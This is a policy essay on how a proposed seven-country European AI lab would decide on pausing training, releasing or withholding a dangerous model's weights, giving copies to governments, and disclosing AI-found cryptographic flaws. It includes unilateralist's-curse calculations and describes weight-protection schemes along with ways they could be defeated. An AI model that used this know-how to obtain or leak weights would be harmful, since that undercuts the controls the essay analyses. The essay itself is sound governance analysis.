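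The best reason for optimism is that a joint lab might have no commercial rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom on safety. When OpenAI considered slowing down in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies, though *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted that agreement might be difficult. Forethought's plan is meant to remove this problem by having members agree to stop frontier training outside the project. Forethought argues that even a few months' pause could be extremely valuable, and a lab with no close competitor could pause that long without losing its lead.

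This would help only if the ban worked and countries outside the project were well behind. The second condition doesn't hold for EFAI, which European governments set up partly because American and Chinese companies were ahead. Governments could also race without a commercial motive, for military advantage or national prestige. If EFAI's members ever seriously debate pausing a large run, at least one of them will argue that Europe must not fall further behind (90% confidence). The prediction would be wrong if a full record of the debate showed no member making that argument.

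## Withholding a finished model

When a training run ends, the seven-state lab has model weights and test results, and people outside the lab will want both. Suppose the finished model can break into many company networks through a flaw in widely used software. The lab must decide whether to release the model publicly, whether to give the weights to its member governments, and whom to tell about the flaw.

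A vote on one of these questions doesn't settle the others. The lab could keep the model from the public, deliver copies to seven defence ministries and warn the software's maker. Or it could release a weakened version without disclosing the flaw.

### Public release

This example assumes that the seven members are EFAI's founders: Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. If a release needs every member's approval, any one of them can block it. Majority voting may not change this much, because boards often prefer consensus even when their rules let them vote. A board that released a model over Finland's objection would also take all the blame if Finland turned out to be right.

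Even under majority voting, the board will probably (70%) hold a model back for at least three months if one member formally objects on national security grounds. This prediction would be wrong if the board overrode the first such objection within three months.

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan makes a release easier to block than weighted voting alone would. In addition to the two-thirds weighted vote, a release would need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The plan suggests nine founders, so any four could block a release. The eight founders other than the United States would share 15% of the equity. If they split it equally, four of them would hold only 7.5% of the votes but could block a release that every other member wanted.

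A lab can also release only some of a model's abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would release Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In a joint lab, firms chosen as testers would get a head start over their competitors, so a government whose companies were left out could hold up the release until the lab added them.

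Members are just as likely to block a release for diplomatic reasons, since Germany objected to the Saudi and Turkish Eurofighter sales because of who the buyers were. In at least one of the first five cases where a member blocks or delays a release, trade or diplomacy will probably matter more than the model's dangers (75%). This forecast would be wrong if board minutes or an inquiry showed that a genuine safety concern was behind all five decisions. Motives are hard to prove, however, because a government that wants a favour can usually find a real risk to cite.

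Germany dropped its Eurofighter vetoes when its government or its interests changed, but a model loses its lead much faster than a fighter jet does. In late 2025, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues) put downloadable models more than six months behind the best closed ones, and only three months behind in some abilities. If the gap stayed that small, a veto on a single model might stop protecting anyone before the next election.

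Elections matter more for standing policies, such as a refusal to release any model with a certain ability. If a government has maintained such a policy for more than a year and then loses office, its successor will probably relax it within a year (60%). A new government can also add a veto that its predecessor never used. Seven countries that each vote about every four years hold nearly two national elections a year in total.

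EFAI has committed itself to open science before anyone knows what its models will be able to do. Even if that promise had no legal force, it would weaken a government's veto over release. Researchers may take jobs expecting to publish, and start-ups may plan products around the weights, so an objecting government would be taking away something they had counted on. A weaker veto is useful against a government that wants to protect a national company, but it is a problem if the model really is dangerous.

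The lab could practice open science without publishing every set of weights. It could publish its test results and smaller models, and decide case by case about the large ones. Publishing detailed training methods is riskier, because a rich competitor could use them to build a similar model.

EFAI will probably adopt a written exception for dangerous models before it finishes its first model above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk (65%). Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies in the leading AI states to press hard against releasing the weights of dangerous models. They give this as a reason for other countries to build their own models, but if a joint lab succeeded, its members' agencies would have the same reason to press it to withhold weights.

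### Copies for the governments that paid

A government that lends a lab its supercomputer for five years will expect to use the resulting model. Abecassis and colleagues list "guaranteed AI access" among the benefits of a multinational partnership. A member could have access without holding a copy of the model, by sending its questions to one running in another country.

Their own warnings about foreign models suggest this will not satisfy everyone. A foreign provider could copy sensitive data, degrade the service or cut it off, and they argue that defence planning and critical infrastructure should not depend on access that someone else can revoke. If the joint model ran in a French data centre, Poland's defence ministry could make the same argument about France.

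A government whose machines helped train the model may already hold a recent copy, so it will not need to ask the lab for one. The lab can order the machines' operators to delete their copies, but it can't easily check that they did. Within a year of the lab finishing a frontier model, at least one government will probably have a complete working copy outside the lab's control (75%). An outside audit that traced every copy and found no such copy would refute this forecast.

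### The unilateralist's curse

Giving several governments a copy of the model creates a problem even if all of them are careful and well-meaning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine 20 countries that could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the risks are too high, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead. When any country can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

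Suppose each of N governments has the same chance p of wrongly deciding to release a model, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one releases it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of seven governments had an independent 5% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would release it is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. For three such models, the chance of at least one wrong release would be about 66%.

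Bostrom and colleagues derive p from errors of judgement. Each government's estimate of a release's value equals the true value plus a random error. In their main example, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, meaning the release would do harm, each government has about a 16% chance of thinking it would do good. The chance of a wrong release is then about 50% with four governments and 70% with seven. A 5% chance per government corresponds to a worse model, with a true value of about −1.6. The curse is therefore most severe for models that look borderline, such as one that scores 38% on a hacking test with a limit of 40%.

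The 30% figure may be too high if the governments all read the same test report. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance would be only 5%. But that figure covers only honest mistakes. A government might also release a model to help its own companies, or have the weights stolen, and those risks also grow with the number of copies.

Vetoes create the same problem "with merely the sign reversed", as Bostrom and colleagues put it. If all seven governments must approve a release and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, a harmless model has a 30% chance of staying locked up. Requiring five approvals out of seven avoids most of both errors:

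| Who can release the weights | Chance that a dangerous model gets out | Chance that a harmless model stays locked up |
|---|---|---|
| Any one government | 30% | Almost zero |
| Any five governments together | 0.0006% | 0.4% |
| Only all seven together | Almost zero | 30% |

The very small numbers again assume independent mistakes.

Governments could also correct for the curse by being more cautious. A government about to release a model alone should ask why the other six have not done so. In a worked example by Bostrom and colleagues, each of two agents should act only if the benefit looks at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and each of four only if it looks at least one standard deviation above. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that rational agents would largely avoid the curse, and that people are wrong to treat it as a flaw in any group whose members can act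 alone. But a cabinet under pressure from its own industry is unlikely to be that cautious.

The correction for a veto is the opposite. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) argues that those who can block a project should raise their estimate of its benefits. This could be dangerous in a lab, because similar reasoning leads doubtful jurors to convict when a verdict must be unanimous.

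Bostrom and colleagues also suggest sharing evidence, holding a majority vote or deferring to existing law. They point out that national law doesn't help when the problem crosses borders, because the country most optimistic about a project is the most likely to allow it. Seven copies under seven national laws would have this weakness, so the members would need a binding common rule on release.

Critics think conformity is often the greater danger. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists pressures that already hold dissenters back, including punishment, group loyalty and lost funding. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most others with the same clearance presumably thought he shouldn't. Armstrong adds that institutions often catch individual mistakes. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria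 drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are meant to find the dangers.

These objections are weaker for model weights, because no later trial can undo a release. Armstrong himself thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories. Ellsberg's case better supports letting a worried employee reveal that a danger exists, which doesn't require releasing the model.

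### Split custody and access without copies

Forethought proposes, if technically feasible, to encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part, so that decrypting them requires two-thirds of the founders to agree. Like the plan's kill switches, this is aimed at the United States, but it would restrain any member. The seven-state lab could encrypt the weights and split the key into seven pieces, using a standard mathematical method that lets any five pieces recover the key while four reveal nothing about it.

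Encrypting the weights protects a stored model much better than one in use. A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the computer may be able to copy them. Some AI chips decrypt data only inside a protected area, but a government with physical control of the chips and years to work on them might get past that protection.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* describes a way to train and run a model without any participant ever holding all the weights. In simplified form, suppose one country's computers multiply their input by a matrix A, and the next country's multiply the result by B, so the model calculates BA. The system picks a random matrix T and changes the two parts to TA and BT⁻¹. The combined result stays the same:

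(BT⁻¹)(TA) = BA

The system keeps replacing T. If a thief copies the first part before T changes to S and the second part afterward, the stolen pieces combine to BS⁻¹TA, which is useless. Changing the matrices every 30 seconds made the model about 3% slower and took 10% more GPU memory.

The tests used models with only 0.5 and 1 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model has. Participants who copied their parts at the same moment could presumably still combine them. The method would also give each country a new kind of veto if the lab had no spare copy of that country's part, because the model could not run without it.

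It would be simpler for the lab to keep the weights and let members use the model over a network, much as companies already sell access to theirs. Forethought would offer a restricted version of this to countries outside the project that agree to stop training frontier models. Network access would probably satisfy universities and health ministries, but an intelligence service would not want to send secret questions to a computer in another country. A user can also train a second model on the first one's answers, copying some of its abilities without seeing the weights.

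### Telling governments about a dangerous finding

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

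The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. But the weaknesses are in the mathematics, so users of the affected systems have to switch algorithms rather than install a patch. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years from now, but have moved it up to the first half of 2027. Most organisations will probably take longer, which is a good reason to keep the methods secret for now.

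Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. A joint lab could likewise publish findings about systems that nobody depends on yet and give defenders time to prepare for the rest.

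Even one government had trouble giving a consistent warning. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency and two other federal bodies announced on 2 December that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings rattled markets and that the government and the companies then coordinated their statements. Seven governments would have to coordinate more agencies, in several languages.

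A seven-state lab would first have to decide whom to tell about the encryption flaw. If it told one government first, that government could protect its own systems, or read other countries' messages, before the rest knew. Telling all seven at once would be fairer but would make a leak more likely. The other 20 EU countries rely on much the same encryption and would have no seat on the board.

At least one member government will probably learn of the lab's first serious finding a day or more before another does (75%), most likely because a national institute tells its own ministry first. Dated records showing that all seven governments heard on the same day would refute this prediction.

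National security services would probably want early notice, a say in the timing of any public warning, and background checks on the staff who work on such findings. They would also want the method, because they cannot fully check a warning or exploit the flaw without knowing how the attack works. The joint statement does not say whether the US government has the companies' methods. In a joint lab, services from at least two member states will probably ask for such methods (80%). This prediction would be wrong if an inquiry with access to secret records found that fewer than two had asked.

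A service that wants to use a flaw has a reason to delay the warning, and under a consensus rule its own government's objection is enough to delay it. The lab could reverse that default by warning all seven cyber-defence agencies at the same time, sharing the method with only a few named people, and setting a date for a public warning that goes ahead unless five members vote to postpone it.

### The case for withholding a model jointly

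A company that withholds a model asks the public to trust its judgement while it also has to satisfy investors. Axios reported that in September OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe enough. A company's managers can reverse a decision to withhold as quickly as they can end a pause, whereas a joint lab would need several governments to agree to the reversal. A joint lab would also have no share price to protect, although EFAI's private partners may still press for a release.

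Joint control can also be more legitimate. Forethought lists this among the advantages of an international project over a purely American one. Bostrom and colleagues note that letting only those able to act vote may be unfair when the decision affects millions of others. The governments of EFAI's seven founding states answer to voters, unlike a company's board, but the states' roughly 270 million people are only about 3% of the world's population.

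The argument is weaker if the seven governments keep the model from everyone else but use it themselves. A country outside the group might see a jointly owned model that can break into networks as a shared weapon. The members could ease some of that suspicion by letting an outside evaluator confirm why they withheld the model and what they are using it for.

A joint lab that judges a model too dangerous to release will probably withhold it for longer than a company would withhold a similar one (60%). Several comparable cases in which companies waited at least as long would refute this. A longer wait could do harm, because software makers might need the same model to find and fix the flaws it can exploit.
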